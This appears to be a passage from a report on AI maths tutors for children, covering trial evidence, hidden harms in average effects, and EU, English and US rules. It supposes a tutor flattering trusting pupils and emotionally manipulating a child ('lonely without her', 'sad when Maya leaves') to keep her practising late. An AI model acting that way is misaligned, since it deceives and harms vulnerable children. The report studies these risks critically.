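On 1 December 2026, Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* reported a study in which one AI tool struggled to give pupils high-quality feedback. The British government plans to offer AI tutors to disadvantaged pupils, but the researchers called the evidence base for them lacking. The study appears to be the one in Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published the same day, which found that AI teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one tuition from a person.

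An auditor looking for false statements might have passed that tutor. Teaching takes more than accuracy, and comparing an AI tutor with human tutors can reveal a weakness that isn't visible in any single message.

*Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search* (Downes, 2026) describes a separate Cambridge experiment, by Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan, in which students aged 16 to 18 worked on hard maths questions with a human tutor, an AI tutor or a search engine. A Xinhua report, *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (张, 2026), gives the results. Students with a human tutor solved the most problems. Those with the AI tutor said they had tried harder, but 19% of them felt stressed afterwards, compared with 6% of those with a human tutor and 32% of those with a search engine. Ennion thinks teachers are better at sensing confusion and frustration and adjusting to them. The study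 covered 149 students at one college and two rounds of 20 minutes, so it doesn't show what would happen over a term.

Trials are also slow, and the developer may have replaced the tutor by the time one ends. *StudentBench* (2026) offers a quicker kind of trial. It randomly assigns students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and compares their gains on questions from the GRE, an American test for entry to graduate school. Students in the AI group don't know which model they have. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. A developer could run a similar trial before every major release, but the learners were mostly 18 to 23, and a version for ten-year-olds would need parents' consent and much more care.

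### What an average can hide

Suppose a tutor raises the scores of 95% of pupils by 0.3 standard deviations and lowers those of the other 5% by a full standard deviation. The average effect is still a gain of 0.235 standard deviations (0.95 × 0.3 − 0.05 × 1), much like Sierra Leone's result. If the 5% are the trusting children with whom the tutor always agrees, the average would not show that they did worse.

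In the Sierra Leone trial, pupils who started with higher scores gained more. The benefit grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation in starting score. Assuming a linear relationship, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below gained only about 0.06. The pupils with the most to learn therefore gained very little, and they are also the least able to tell when a tutor is wrong.

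A test score can also miss harm that has nothing to do with maths. If a tutor kept Maya practising until eleven at night by saying it would be lonely without her, her score on fractions might well improve. To detect the harm, researchers would have to record bedtimes, ask her parents, or read what the tutor said.

Readers also need to know which average a report is citing. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan chose to "anchor on" a gain of 0.14 standard deviations from the Tennessee trial. That is the trial's estimated effect of a full year of active participation. The effect on all the pupils assigned to the program was about half that. Khan founded the organisation that makes Khanmigo, though he says it had no part in designing or running the study.

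### What the rules require

Laws and official standards could force developers to run such checks. Most of the existing ones were written with other dangers in mind.

The EU's AI Act treats some educational AI systems as high-risk, including those that evaluate learning outcomes and use them to steer a pupil's learning. A school tutor that marks Maya's answers and picks her next problem could well qualify, but a general chatbot she asks about fractions at home probably would not, because the category depends on the provider's intended use. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve and declare an appropriate level of accuracy, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest, so schools should confirm the current date.

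A different part of the Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age in order to distort their behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This is the closest these rules come to banning the manipulation of children, but it would probably not cover a tutor that claims to be sad when Maya leaves unless the consequences were serious.

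England's Department for Education publishes product safety standards for generative AI in schools. They cover areas including filtering, monitoring, privacy and testing, and a January 2026 revision extended them to manipulation and children's cognitive and emotional development. As written, they come closer than the other rules to addressing the failures described in this report. But they are guidance for schools and suppliers, they set no maximum error rate, and they don't apply to an app that Maya's father has installed at home.

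American federal rules for AI tutors mostly concern data. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act protects school records and lets parents inspect them, and these records may include tutor conversations that a school keeps. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get parental consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Neither law requires a tutor's answers to be correct. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could pursue a company that advertised a tutor as never wrong, but usually only after children had used it.

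States have started to regulate companion chatbots. Since January 2026, California has required operators of these chatbots to remind users they know are minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break, at least every three hours. A tutor that covers only maths probably falls outside the law.

| Rule | Errors | Sycophancy | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, for systems that qualify | Not by name | Only indirectly |
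| EU AI Act, ban on exploiting age | No | Only in extreme cases | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| England's product standards | Partly, through testing | Partly, through emotional development and manipulation | Yes, as guidance |
| US federal privacy laws | No | No | No |
| California's companion law | No | No | Slightly, through reminders |

Sycophancy has the weakest oversight. A regulator can define a data breach fairly easily, but it is much harder to write a rule that distinguishes encouraging a child from agreeing with her too readily.

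### Should schools ban AI or supervise it?

Some school districts are restricting AI rather than waiting for better rules. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* reports that the country's two largest districts announced limits in September 2026. New York City announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students. These limits prevent a tutor's errors, sycophancy and manipulation only by removing the tutor.

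There is a good case for banning AI tutors, at least for young children. A ten-year-old who is new to a topic can barely tell a tutor's right answers from its wrong ones, and her teacher doesn't have eight hours a week to read transcripts. None of the three large trials included children of primary-school age. Like the rule about not leaving with strangers, a ban also spares a child from having to judge anyone's honesty. A pupil with a good teacher probably loses little if the school waits a year or two for better evidence.

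But a school's ban doesn't apply at home, where Maya met the false rule on her own tablet. A ban might have made matters worse by giving her a reason not to mention the tutor to her teacher. Waiting also hurts some children more than others. Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of their program at about $15 per pupil per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. A human tutor may teach fractions better, but many families can't afford one.

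The case for supervised use rests largely on evidence from Sierra Leone, where teachers chose the goals, wrote the opening questions and led the class discussions. A teacher's presence alone may not be enough, since many of the children in the Scratch lessons overtrusted Gemini even with a teacher there.

Teachers' control over the tasks may help in richer countries too. Barshay describes Goblins, a maths tutor offered to 6,000 middle-schoolers in Arizona, where teachers chose the problems. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Pupils were not randomly assigned, so the more frequent users may have scored higher because they were keener on maths.

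Some decent evidence supports lessons for teenagers in which a teacher stays in charge. There is no comparable trial for children of Maya's age, so a temporary limit on AI tutors in school seems reasonable if somebody uses the time to run one. Schools could also base the limit on what children already know instead of their age, and allow a tutor only for revision.

A district that wants to end its ban could do so in a few schools at a time, chosen by lottery, and compare their pupils' results with those of pupils in the schools still waiting. Some children would get the tutor a year later than others, but the district would find out whether it helps before giving it to everyone.
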